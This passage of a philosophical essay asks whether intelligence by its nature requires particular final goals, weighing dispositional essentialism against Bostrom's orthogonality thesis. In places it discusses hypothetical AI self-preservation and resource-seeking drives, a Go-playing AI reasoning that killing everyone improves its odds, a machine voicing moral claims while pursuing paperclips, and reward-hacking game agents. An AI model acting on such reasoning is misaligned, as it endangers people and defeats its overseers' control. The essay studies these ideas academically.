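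Bird also thinks that Tugby misidentifies what is mysterious about goal-directedness. Bird is puzzled by cases where a *representation* of the goal directs what something does, as when he directs himself to write the review. A heart pumps blood without representing the pumping. A thermostat does represent a goal, through the numbers on its dial, but plausibly only because designers and users intend the numbers that way. Bird thinks that if an exact duplicate came into existence by accident, this "swamp-thermostat" would not be a thermostat unless someone started using it as one.

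Tugby responds to the swamp-thermostat case by suggesting that a system can be directed at an outcome because of how it works now, even if it came about by accident. He also cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's case of a weapon that persistently hunts down people its designers never meant it to kill. The designers' intentions don't settle what the weapon is directed at. This seems right for the kind of goal that makes a machine dangerous, since the victims would be no safer if we decided that the weapon was not really pursuing them.

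But the answer does not deal with Bird's point about representation. An AI that plans how to make paperclips has to represent paperclips in some way to compare one plan with another. Tugby rejects the idea that every goal-directed system represents its goal, because he finds it implausible that thermostats literally do. So his theory explains how something can have a goal without representing it, but the essentialist still needs an account of agents that do represent their goals.

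Bird's last example involves two thermostats of the same design. On one, the printing around the dial has slipped without the user noticing, so when she turns the pointer to 20, the thermostat heats the room to 18°C. On the other, the printing is in the right place, and the user has turned the pointer to 18. The two pointers are at the same angle, and the thermostats have all the same powers, so they would behave the same way in any circumstances. Yet Bird says that the thermostat with the slipped dial is failing to achieve its goal of heating the room to 20°C, while the accurate one is achieving its goal of 18°C. If so, things with the same powers can have different goals. Tugby can't explain this failure as he explained the missile's, because nothing is interfering with the thermostat.

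The best reply is that the thermostat with the slipped dial has the goal of 18°C, not 20°C, and succeeds. The user wants 20°C, and she fails to get it because the dial misleads her. This fits Tugby's view that a machine's goals don't depend on anyone's intentions, although it means giving up the natural thought that the thermostat itself is doing badly.

The reply has to be different for an agent that represents its own goal. Suppose a walker means to go to one village, but her compass is faulty and she heads for another. A second walker means to go to that other village and takes the same path. For a while they behave exactly alike, but the first walker's goal is not the village she is heading for. Tugby can say that the walkers have different powers, because the first would turn back if she discovered her mistake and the second would keep going. A thermostat can't discover that its dial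 has slipped. So Tugby's theory works better for agents that can correct their mistakes than Bird's example suggests, unless two such agents could have different goals and still do the same things in every possible situation.

### A goal and a skill as different powers

If Tugby is right, the goal of reaching a village is a power of the walker. It doesn't follow that it is the same power as her skill at finding her way. The two walkers can be equally good at reading maps and judging distances while heading for different places. A walker can also change her mind about where to go without getting better or worse at reading maps. If her goal and her skill are both powers, they are separate ones, like an electron's mass and charge, and dispositional essentialism doesn't imply that this goal must come with this skill.

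Tugby's example of a doctor supports the same conclusion. A doctor seems to have both a power to heal people and a power to murder them, which might suggest that she has contrary goals. Tugby replies that a benevolent doctor has an immediate power to heal but has the power to murder only at one remove, because she would first have to undergo a radical psychological change, which might give her the immediate power. The example doesn't require her to forget any medicine. She would lose her benevolence, and the same knowledge of the body would then serve her new goal.

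The essentialist might answer that some systems are what they are because of their goals. Tugby agrees with Nagel that we identify types of goal-directed system at least partly by what they are directed at. Something with no disposition to help regulate temperature would not be a thermostat. Perhaps, in the same way, nothing would count as an intelligent system unless it had certain aims. But a thermostat's type determines only that it regulates temperature, not what temperature it is set to, and a thermostat set to 18°C can work just as well as one set to 25°C. To exclude Bostrom's paperclip maker, the nature of intelligence would have to determine something more like the setting.

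She could also argue that intelligence is itself a goal-directed power, so there is no need to look for a second one. Intelligence does seem to pass Tugby's test, since a good planner can start from many positions and finds another route when the first is blocked. But a power is plastic and persistent *with respect to* an outcome, and we still have to say what that outcome is. A walker who is good at finding her way will get round a flooded road, but which village she reaches depends on where she wants to go.

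## What intelligence is a capacity to do

Essentialists distinguish powers by their manifestations. Solubility is a capacity to dissolve, so something that could never dissolve is not soluble. If intelligence is a power, then whether any aims belong to its nature depends on what it is a capacity to do. On one view, close to how Bostrom uses the word, it is a capacity to succeed at whatever goal the agent happens to have. This makes dispositional essentialism an argument *for* the orthogonality thesis. On the rival view, intelligence also includes judging which goals are worth having.

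### Success at any goal

AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the goal-neutral answer in mathematical form. They started from psychologists' definitions and noticed that many involve succeeding at something, without specifying what. Sternberg, for example, observed that some people want good grades and others want to be good at basketball. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

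To measure this, they needed a way to give an agent a goal. An agent with a built-in goal would be limited to that one, and not every agent understands language. So they use a reward signal, much as people train dogs with food. In each environment the agent receives numbers that indicate how good its situation is, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

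where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
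- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so success in simple environments counts most. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess extremely well but gets a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments.

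Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness therefore looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the weighting's appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter admit that measuring complexity with a different reference computer can reverse the ranking of two agents. This is awkward for an essentialist who wants to use the formula to define a power, because the nature of a property can't depend on which computer someone picks. But the basic idea of intelligence as success at many goals doesn't need this weighting.

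### One planner and three destinations

Suppose a program plans routes for a delivery van. The roads on its map, with driving times in minutes, are depot to market (2), depot to bridge (4), market to bridge (1), market to school (7), bridge to school (3), bridge to hospital (5), school to quarry (5) and hospital to quarry (2). The program repeatedly picks the place the van can reach soonest, out of those it has not already picked, and checks whether going through that place gives a quicker route to anywhere else. It stops when it picks the destination.

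| Step | Place picked | Minutes from depot | Quickest route from depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Market | 2 | Direct |
| 2 | Bridge | 3 | Market |
| 3 | School | 6 | Market, bridge |
| 4 | Hospital | 8 | Market, bridge |
| 5 | Quarry | 10 | Market, bridge, hospital |

The program stops searching after step 3 if the destination is the school, after step 4 if it is the hospital, and after step 5 if it is the quarry. Until it stops, it does exactly the same thing whatever the destination.

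Suppose two vans run this program. The open van goes wherever a dispatcher tells it to. In the fixed van, someone has replaced the dispatcher's instruction with "quarry", so it always drives to the quarry. If the dispatcher tells each van to go to each of the three places in turn, the open van succeeds three times and the fixed van once.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same ranking. We can treat each trip as an environment where reaching the right place earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. If the shortest programs describing the school, hospital and quarry trips are, say, 3, 4 and 5 bits long, the trips have weights of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Counting only these environments, the open van scores 7/32 and the fixed van 1/32. Yet the two vans contain the same planner, and the fixed van drives to the quarry just as well as the open one.

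A more extreme case is an agent that works out which actions will bring the least reward and then takes them. It would score lower than an agent that acted at random, although it would have to predict and plan very well to do so. Legg and Hutter set such agents aside when they give random behaviour the lowest score. So the formula measures planning skill only in agents that are trying to get the reward.

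Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, an AI model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model's answer counts as an attempt at addition if the best explanation of the answer is that the model was adding, and they don't assume that models have wills. To test for an attempt, they propose checking whether the answer changes when, and only when, the input changes in a way that affects the sum.

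If a user told a chatbot to answer 57 to everything and then asked for 23 + 34, it would answer correctly, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. It wouldn't be trying to add, so its success would be no evidence that it can. The same applies to failures. The fixed van still goes to the quarry when the dispatcher changes the instruction from "school" to "hospital", so it was never trying to reach either, and its failures don't show that it couldn't.

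But a van that never tries to reach the school gives no evidence that it would succeed, either. Harding and Sharadin warn against attributing a capability to a model based on a very narrow range of attempts. Overwriting the stored destination and watching what the van does could provide more evidence, but it is unclear whether this tests the same van under new conditions or turns it into a different van.

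### Does the intelligence belong to the agent or the planner?

Harding and Sharadin face a similar problem with language models. They identify a model with its core function, which takes a text and scores each possible next fragment. They treat the prompt and the method for choosing among fragments as background conditions, because testers vary them, and they count anything testers always hold fixed as part of the model. They describe the boundary between model and background as largely a matter of convention. That is reasonable for testing models, but it is less help to an essentialist, who needs a fact about which thing has the power.

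If the intelligence belongs to the whole agent, including its goal, then on the goal-neutral answer the fixed van is less intelligent than the open one. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is not very intelligent either, since it fails at nearly every task that has nothing to do with paperclips. The nature of intelligence would then exclude a fixed devotion to paperclips, as the essentialist wants, but it would also exclude every other fixed goal. A machine that cared only about human welfare would be no more intelligent than the paperclip maximizer. And a machine that turned the world into paperclips would be just as effective whether or not people called it intelligent.

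One goal would remain, since the highest-scoring agents are those that pursue reward. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run in full. An essentialist could claim that the final goal of getting reward therefore belongs to intelligence. But Legg and Hutter introduced reward only to let an agent know what to do, and they grant that the setup is a simplification. They write that a more accurate setup would have a separate "goal system" that rewarded the agent according to the state of the world. They put this system inside the environment because that was enough for their purposes. Once it is separate again, one part sets goals and another achieves them, much as in the van.

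So it seems better to say that the intelligence belongs to the planner. Harding and Sharadin's treatment of content filters supports this. If a model can write dangerous instructions but a perfect filter blocks them all, the model and filter together can't produce the instructions, but the model still has the general ability to write them. Similarly, the stored destination stops the fixed van from reaching the school but doesn't make its planner any worse.

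If the intelligence belongs to the planner, its manifestation is finding a way to whatever goal the planner receives. A program in which every line refers to the quarry would not have the same power. Openness to many goals is then essential to intelligence, which has it in every possible world where it exists. Premise 3 of the essentialist's argument, that the directedness of intelligence includes certain final goals, is therefore false. A defender of Bostrom can also use the essence of intelligence, rather than Hume's dictum, to explain why intelligence and final goals can vary independently.

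This doesn't quite prove the orthogonality thesis. It shows that the planner would find a route to the school if given that destination, but not that some possible agent has the school as its final goal. Something about agents, as opposed to planners, might rule out certain goals. But an essentialist who relied on this would be placing the obstacle outside intelligence, and so giving up the claim that intelligence itself requires certain aims.

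### Powers for opposite outcomes

Aristotle thought some powers are open in this way. In the *Metaphysics*, he distinguishes powers that involve reason from those that don't. Something hot can only heat, but medicine can produce either health or disease, because a person who understands health also understands what it is to lack it.

Aristotle then argues that such a power can't determine how it is used. When something hot touches something it can heat, it has to heat it. If medical knowledge worked in the same way, a doctor who met a patient would have to cure and harm the patient at once, which is impossible. Aristotle concludes that "there must, then, be something else that decides", which he says is desire or will. When the doctor has the desire and the circumstances are right, the doctor acts on it. The open van has the same structure, since its planner can reach any of the three places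 and the dispatcher decides which. Aristotle thought only living things have rational powers, so he would not have attributed one to a van. But his argument depends on one power serving opposite ends, and the planner does this too.

Aristotle says that a science deals with one of two opposites by its own nature and with the other only, in a way, accidentally. Medicine is about health, and covers disease as the absence of health. An essentialist could likewise say that intelligence is by nature for some good end, even though people can use it for bad ones. Shaikh (2019) gives this some support in *Aristotle's Theory of Powers*, reading each Aristotelian power as directed at a single end, though Shaikh is not sure that this is true of every power.

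But the asymmetry is in how we understand health and disease, and it doesn't make doctors want to heal. It is also hard to see a corresponding asymmetry for planning in general, since a quarry is not the absence of a school in the way that disease is the absence of health.

Contemporary philosophers of action discuss a related idea, the two-way power, which is a single power to do something or not to do it. Many think that agents have such powers and that salt and electrons don't. In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Steward (2020) defends the idea against a dilemma posed by Kim Frost. Frost's premise is that powers differ by what they are powers to do. If a single description covers both ways of using a two-way power, the power is really one-way. If no single description covers both, it is hard to see why the power counts as one and not two.

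The same dilemma arises for planning. If "finding a way to whatever goal the planner receives" accurately describes one power, then intelligence is a one-way power, like solubility, and its one outcome is general enough to leave the goal open. If the description is too much of a mixture to be one outcome, then the van has separate powers to find the school, the hospital and the quarry, and "intelligence" is a name for a large collection of such powers, some of which an agent could have without the others. But a power to find the school is not a desire to go there, so the essentialist is no closer to a required final goal in this case than in the first.

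Frost's solution, as Steward explains it, goes back to Aristotle's rational powers. It rejects the assumption that whenever someone exercises a power, they do what the power is properly a power to do. Medicine could then be properly a power to heal even if poisoning someone is also an exercise of it. Steward solves the dilemma differently. Frost's solution would let an essentialist say that intelligence is properly for the good, but she would also have to accept that planning a world full of paperclips can be an exercise of intelligence, and Bostrom's thesis requires little more than that.

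### Judging which goals are worth having

So far the essentialist has accepted that intelligence is a matter of finding means, but she could reject this. People do use "intelligent" as a term of approval, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that it is a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates, like "healthy". They say that every definition of human-level AI involves a choice about what is valuable. OpenAI's charter, for instance, refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

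This is a good reason to doubt that any definition of intelligence is completely neutral. But the values in a definition are those of the people who wrote it, and a system can do economically valuable work without valuing the economy. If what counts as intelligence depends on what people value, intelligence is also less likely to be a real property with a nature of its own, which the essentialist needs it to be.

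The usual case for thinking that AI could destroy humanity assumes that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that no single sense of "intelligence" makes both premises true. They think the orthogonality thesis is true of *instrumental* intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal. The claim about losing control is true of *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. Since people can reflect on their goals and change them, a generally intelligent machine should be able to as well.

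They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways of carrying out orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war. This example supports less than they want, because the battle is only an instrumental goal and the general never questions whether to win the war. The van's planner does something similar on a small scale when it discards the direct road to the bridge because the road through the market is quicker. Their example of an adult playing chess with a child is better, because the adult may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

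Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI suppose that such a system could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances, but would never realise that killing everyone is bad or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to draw the line there. They see no reason why a system that can work out what is relevant to its goal would not notice that the goal itself is open to question.

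Olle Häggström, one of the philosophers' targets, replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that "accessible" can mean two things: that an agent can consider a claim, or that it will conclude the claim is true. A superintelligent Go player can certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad, since people can. Whether it will conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on whether the claim is true, because more intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine's only standard, then killing everyone isn't bad, and the machine will be right not to believe that it is.

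Häggström says the same about reflection. An agent deciding whether to give up paperclips for the preservation of ecosystems needs a criterion. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it will judge by the number of paperclips, and by that criterion switching is nearly always a mistake. It would switch under unusual pressure, for example if a more powerful machine offered it 10¹⁷ paperclips to do so and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise, but then it would be switching for the sake of paperclips. So he sees no need for a second kind of intelligence, and thinks all of it can count as instrumental.

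The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't rise above its goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did this never had the goal of maximizing paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. The same reply would work against any example, including the adult who lets the child win, which makes it less convincing. Häggström concedes that he is assuming an agent can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

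For him to be wrong, he says, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. Even if it were true, it might not protect people. If pleasure were the only good, for example, a superintelligent machine might replace humans with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter.

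An essentialist could try to supply the last condition by saying that intelligence is a power to recognise worthwhile goals and adopt them. But this doesn't quite fit Müller and Cannon's view. They expect a machine that starts with a bizarre goal to reflect on it and revise it. Until then, the machine has both general intelligence and the bizarre goal, whereas the essentialist's argument requires that combination to be impossible, even for a moment. If she says that the power manifests when the machine revises its goal, the power might never manifest, and the machine could keep the bizarre goal indefinitely.

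She might do better to claim that judging a goal worthwhile already involves wanting it to some degree. Otherwise the capacity to judge goals could work like medical knowledge, which can be used to heal or to harm. Someone who can tell which goals are worth having can also tell which are not, and would need a further desire to settle which to pursue.

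## Aims said to belong to intelligence by its nature

A power is always a power for something in particular, so the essentialist must name the aim she thinks intelligence requires. Philosophers have suggested truth, the good, and power in the everyday sense of strength and resources.

For the dispositional essentialist's objection to work, the aim has to belong to everything intelligent, not just to humans or animals. The agent also has to hold the aim as a goal, not just be judged by it, since judges can mark a dive by how little it splashes whether or not the diver cares about splashing. And the aim has to exclude many other final goals, or the orthogonality thesis needs only a minor amendment.

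### Truth

Of the proposed aims, truth is the most closely connected to intelligence in Bostrom's sense, because nobody can plan well from false predictions. Most of the discussion concerns belief. In 1973 Bernard Williams introduced the slogan that belief aims at truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* says he was summing up the facts that we assess beliefs as true or false, that to believe something is to believe that it is true, and that someone who says "I believe it's raining" is cautiously claiming that it is raining. These facts do not involve anyone pursuing a goal.

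Later philosophers use the slogan for a single feature that distinguishes belief from other attitudes. It is a mistake to believe that snow is black, but not to imagine it. Some, including Ralph Wedgwood, hold that this feature is part of the nature of belief, as a certain chemical composition is part of the nature of water. Others say only that it is part of our concept of belief, as being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor. The essentialist needs the claim about nature, and some philosophers argue that it doesn't follow from the claim about the concept.

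She also needs the aim to be a real goal. Hiding something requires such a goal, because you can't hide a key from someone without having the goal that they won't find it. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, deny that belief works the same way. Many beliefs come from perception, and someone who hears thunder believes there is thunder without having tried to find anything out. So if every belief aims at truth, the "aim" must sometimes be just a mechanism that keeps beliefs in line with the facts. Similarly, a person's body can keep itself at 37°C without the person having that temperature as a goal.

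Shah and Velleman think that the concept of belief also includes a standard, that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. They start from what happens when people wonder whether to believe something. If a neighbour tells you a strange story, the only way to decide whether to believe it is to ask whether it is true. Deciding whether to assume it for the sake of argument is different, since you can assume something because doing so is useful. Their reasoning is roughly this:

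1. Wishful thinking sometimes influences what people believe. So an attitude can be a belief even if it responds only weakly to evidence.
2. If a weak response to evidence were all there was to belief, someone wondering whether to believe the story could weigh its truth against other things, such as how comforting it would be.
3. But people who are wondering whether to believe something can't do this. The question of truth pushes out every other question.
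4. If belief had to respond strongly to evidence, that would explain step 3, but then an attitude that owed something to wishful thinking would not be a belief at all, contrary to step 1.
5. So something else must explain step 3. Anyone who asks whether to believe the story is already applying the standard that a belief is correct only if true. People who aren't asking the question don't have to apply the standard, so wishful thinking can still affect them.

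This is a good argument for a standard, but a standard can apply to people who don't care about it. Wedgwood compares truth to the rules of chess, which apply to every move in a game. They apply equally to a father trying to lose to his daughter. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that belief even has a special standard of its own. He thinks any sound advice about what to believe comes from more general considerations, such as moral or personal value. On his view, truth might matter to a planner only because of other things it wanted.

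Every good planner probably has some mechanism that keeps its predictions accurate, but this rules out very few final goals. Shah and Velleman consider the goal of accepting a claim *only if* it is true, though they decline to attribute it to every believer. This goal is much weaker than wanting to know every truth, and an agent with few beliefs and no curiosity could achieve it. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would fully achieve it for claims about steel if it never accepted a false one.

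Even an agent that wants to be wrong could have a mechanism of this kind. An agent that wanted to believe the moon was made of green cheese could not simply decide to believe it, but it could arrange to be hypnotised into believing it. Until then, it could plan as well as any other agent, like the mind Bostrom mentions that has an urgent desire to be stupid.

### Happiness and the good

Aquinas comes closer to the essentialist's view, because he thinks a thing's aims follow from what it is. In question 80 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that some inclination follows from every form, which is the nature that makes a thing what it is. Fire, for example, tends to rise. Animals perceive things and want or avoid what they perceive. Beings with intellect can also want what they understand, and Aquinas calls this ability the will. With it, people can hate thieves in general,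 not just a particular thief. He thinks every being with intellect has a will, including angels and God.

In question 82 he argues that the will necessarily wants happiness, just as the intellect necessarily accepts first principles, for example that nothing can both be and not be. Most truths don't compel the intellect, since people can doubt them until they see how they follow from first principles. Most goods don't compel the will either, because a person can be happy without them. Aquinas thinks complete happiness consists in seeing God, but even God doesn't compel the will in this life, since nobody can yet see with certainty that happiness depends on God.

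In question 10 of the *Prima Secundae*, Aquinas argues that the will can't reject something that is good from every point of view. But any particular good lacks something, so a person can turn it down by attending to what it lacks, as when someone refuses a healing medicine because it tastes bitter. Only happiness, the complete good, lacks nothing, and a person can avoid willing even that at a given moment by not thinking about it. So the goal that comes with intellect is the good in general, which leaves nearly every particular goal open.

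Aquinas does name some particular goods that people want by nature, such as knowing the truth, existing and living. He derives these from the whole nature of a human being, and of the three, he connects only knowledge specifically with the intellect. He adds that people necessarily want to exist and live because they can't reach happiness otherwise, which makes these goals at least partly means. Of the three, knowledge is therefore the essentialist's best candidate for a more definite goal that intelligence requires. But an agent could give knowledge so little weight that it made almost all the same choices as one that wanted only paperclips.

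Aquinas holds that every being with an intellect wants happiness. In this respect, happiness suits the essentialist better than truth does. This desire rules out wanting something without seeing any good in it. A paperclip maximizer that saw paperclips as good would meet this condition, just as Aquinas's gluttons do when they look for happiness in food.

Costa, in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, draws a much stronger conclusion from Aquinas's psychology, that a machine with an intellect greater than ours would not exterminate humanity. But Aquinas believed in beings with greater intellects than ours that want to harm us. In questions 63 and 64 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, he says that the fallen angels kept all their natural knowledge and that their wills are fixed on evil. Costa's exception for people whose passions get in the way doesn't apply to the angels, who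 have no bodies and so no bodily passions. Aquinas also says that the first sin did not require ignorance. The fallen angel wanted something good, its own happiness, but sought it without regard to the order that God had set.

A Thomist, or follower of Aquinas, could reply that enough knowledge does make a bad will impossible, since Aquinas thinks that anyone who sees God directly can no longer turn away from him. But he also says that no created mind can see God by its own natural powers. Making a mind better at prediction and planning would not bring it any closer to seeing God, so this exception does not support the claim that goodness comes with greater intelligence.

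### Power for its own sake

The philosopher Nick Land thinks intelligence has aims of its own, and that they have nothing to do with morality. His blog post *Against Orthogonality* starts from the drives that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described, such as self-preservation, efficiency, creativity and getting resources. Almost any final goal requires these as means. Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and that every final value nature has produced is an overgrown instrumental one.

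In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack quotes the main passages and accepts that nearly every goal brings others with it, as reading *Hamlet* requires learning to read. Pollack also finds it plausible that loyalty and love began as adaptations that helped people pass on their genes. But Pollack says that Land can't know there are no purposes beyond nature, and that if there are none, people are free to choose any goals they like, which is close to what the orthogonality thesis implies.

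Land's remark about overgrowth also counts against his conclusion. A taste for sweetness once led people to ripe fruit, and now people eat sweets because they like them. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped people's own children survive, but parents also love adopted children. If final goals arise in this way, means have turned into many different final goals, most of which are not on Omohundro's list. That supports the view that intelligent beings can want all sorts of things.

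Another of Land's posts, *Will-to-Think*, adapts a story that people often use to explain why an intelligent agent would protect its goals. In the original story, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. In Land's version, the pill would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks that refusing this pill is self-defeating, because it means trusting something else over intelligence to decide what to do. But Gandhi could use all his intelligence to conclude that the pill might turn him into a murderer. Relying on intelligence to make a decision doesn't commit him to wanting more of it regardless of what it does to his values.

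Le's *What AI Wants* reaches a similar conclusion from Nietzsche's notebooks. Le argues that power is what we really want, because pursuing almost any end requires pursuing power as a means. Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to want to preserve themselves, protect their goals and improve their own intelligence. Le ranks such drives, with creation and mastery above self-preservation. In Le's view, a superintelligence given the task of counting sand would come to see the task as a means to power, and it might sacrifice itself to create something stronger.

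To support this ranking, Le cites two early psychoanalysts, Lou Salomé and Sabina Spielrein, who noticed that cells destroy themselves when they fuse to form a new organism. Salomé also wrote about mothers who would risk their lives for their children. But these mothers usually want their children to live, which is different from wanting there to be more power in the world.

The chapter *Artificial Will* extends the argument to the essence of intelligence. It argues that pursuing anything at all requires cunning, creativity and resources, so every intelligent system has a built-in basic drive to pursue them. It criticises both Bostrom and the philosopher Reza Negarestani for refusing to look for such drives in the nature of intelligence. Negarestani thinks that a true intelligence must be able to reshape its own goals endlessly. Le's (2024) doctoral thesis, also called *Artificial Will*,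 argues more cautiously that a machine as intelligent as people *might* not pursue the goals they give it, because more fundamental drives could override them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for that possibility.

The stronger argument depends on inferring that power is the real end from the premise that every end requires power, which doesn't follow. Train passengers all need a ticket, wherever they are going, but they want it for the sake of the journey, and very few travel in order to have one.

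We can see the difference by comparing two machines. Each starts with 100 tonnes of steel and has ten years. Each year, a machine can either invest all its steel in mines and mills, which doubles the amount, or turn all of it into paperclips. One machine wants only paperclips, and the other wants only power, which here means steel. The paperclip machine does best if it invests for nine years, which gives it

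100 × 2⁹ = 51,200 tonnes,

and makes paperclips in the tenth. The other machine invests in the tenth year too and finishes with 102,400 tonnes. For nine years nobody could tell the machines apart by watching them, and both would look like Le's superintelligence. But in the tenth year the paperclip machine spends all its power on paperclips.

If there were no final year, the paperclip machine would always get more paperclips by waiting another year, so it might never make any. Its behaviour would then match the other machine's forever. This is the best case for saying that a means has replaced an end. But if investing stopped paying, only the paperclip machine would start making paperclips. Someone who thinks in terms of dispositions should count that as a real difference, even if it never shows in what the machines do.

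Land and Le both say that *almost* any end requires power. An aim that belonged to the nature of intelligence would have no exceptions, so a hermit who was good at planning and whose final goal was to own nothing and command nobody would be a counterexample. If power for its own sake were the only possible final goal, that would refute Bostrom's thesis and exclude far more goals than an aim at truth or happiness does. But it would exclude concern for people along with the desire for paperclips.

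### Moral insight without moral motivation

People who expect a superintelligent machine to behave well usually expect it to be moral, which is more specific than aiming at Aquinas's good in general. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung answers two arguments for this expectation.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning moral values and learning to respond to the other features of a situation depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths also have problems with nonmoral thinking. If he is right, moral sensitivity might be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. Railton doesn't say that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, but his view suggests that one is unlikely.

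Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning is different from wanting to act morally. A machine could judge what it ought to do better than anyone else, and write excellent papers on ethics, while wanting only to make paperclips. Like Häggström, Dung adds that the machine could reconsider this goal without having any motive to change it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that moral knowledge is enough for moral motivation. It may not fully answer Railton, who writes of being "responsive" to moral features, because a responsive agent might be moved by these features as well as notice them. The essentialist would then need evidence that this kind of responsiveness comes with intelligence in every possible mind, but studies of psychopaths cover only human minds.

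People sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence might not. One of Dung's suggestions is that humans' final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This seems too narrow, because hunger strikers can care about justice for its own sake, and more than they care about food. Dung's better suggestion is that, in many AI systems, a process separate from the system's reasoning may fix its goals, and that this may not be true of people.

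The other argument comes from metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are. It has the same parts as Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order, but adds strong moral internalism as a reason to accept the last part. Strong moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If this is true, a superintelligence that knew objective moral truths would seem bound to be motivated by them.

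In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65.35% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41.18% did so for internalism. If the same people answered both questions, at least 6.5% hold both views, since the two percentages add up to 106.5%, and at most 41.2% do. Dung thinks that people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably not near the top of that range.

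Many internalists hold only that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung argues that even the strong form doesn't make a superintelligence moral. Strong internalists accept that there are amoralists, people who can explain why an act is wrong but don't care. They say that amoralists don't *really* judge the act to be wrong, perhaps because they use the word "wrong" without its full meaning. Similarly, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it doesn't rule out a machine that behaves this way.

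The same reply works against an essentialist who says that judging a goal worthwhile already involves wanting it. On that view, a machine that doesn't want the goal hasn't judged it worthwhile. The essentialist could add that the machine therefore misses a truth and is less than fully intelligent. But it could still predict which acts people would condemn and what they would do about it, and it would need only those predictions to plan for paperclips as well as a machine that made the judgement.

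According to Dung, someone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis has to show that having or learning certain problem-solving abilities requires particular final goals. This is nearly what the essentialist claims in premise 3, but a goal needed only for *learning* an ability would not be enough for her argument. If a machine had to be curious to become a good planner, engineers might be able to remove its curiosity afterwards, or build a copy of the finished planner without it.

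Dung thinks that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as possible, gives some evidence against the essentialist. Researchers can train systems to excel at getting almost any kind of reward, provided the rewards are not too rare. Some game-playing systems have become very good at earning rewards in pointless ways, such as moving in circles indefinitely, instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung treats the reward as, in effect, the system's final goal, which is open to question, and admits that it is unclear whether the abilities of a superintelligence could also come from almost any reward.

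### A nearby capacity without the aim

Suppose Dung and the other critics are wrong, and real intelligence includes concern for others. There might still be a capacity, which we could call *cleverness*, that makes its bearer just as good at prediction and planning but doesn't include the concern. Bostrom could then stop using the word "intelligence" and claim that more or less any level of cleverness could be combined with more or less any final goal. Anyone afraid of intelligent machines with bad goals would have just as much reason to be afraid of clever ones.

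David Enoch made a similar point about agency in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). One of his targets was Velleman, who argues in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* that action has its own aim, which determines what counts as success in action as such. Roughly, this aim is to understand what one is doing. Velleman once gave the example of someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why, and stops. According to the philosopher Phil Clark, Velleman wants to show that morality can be objective by explaining first how reasons for acting can be objective and then how they support morality.

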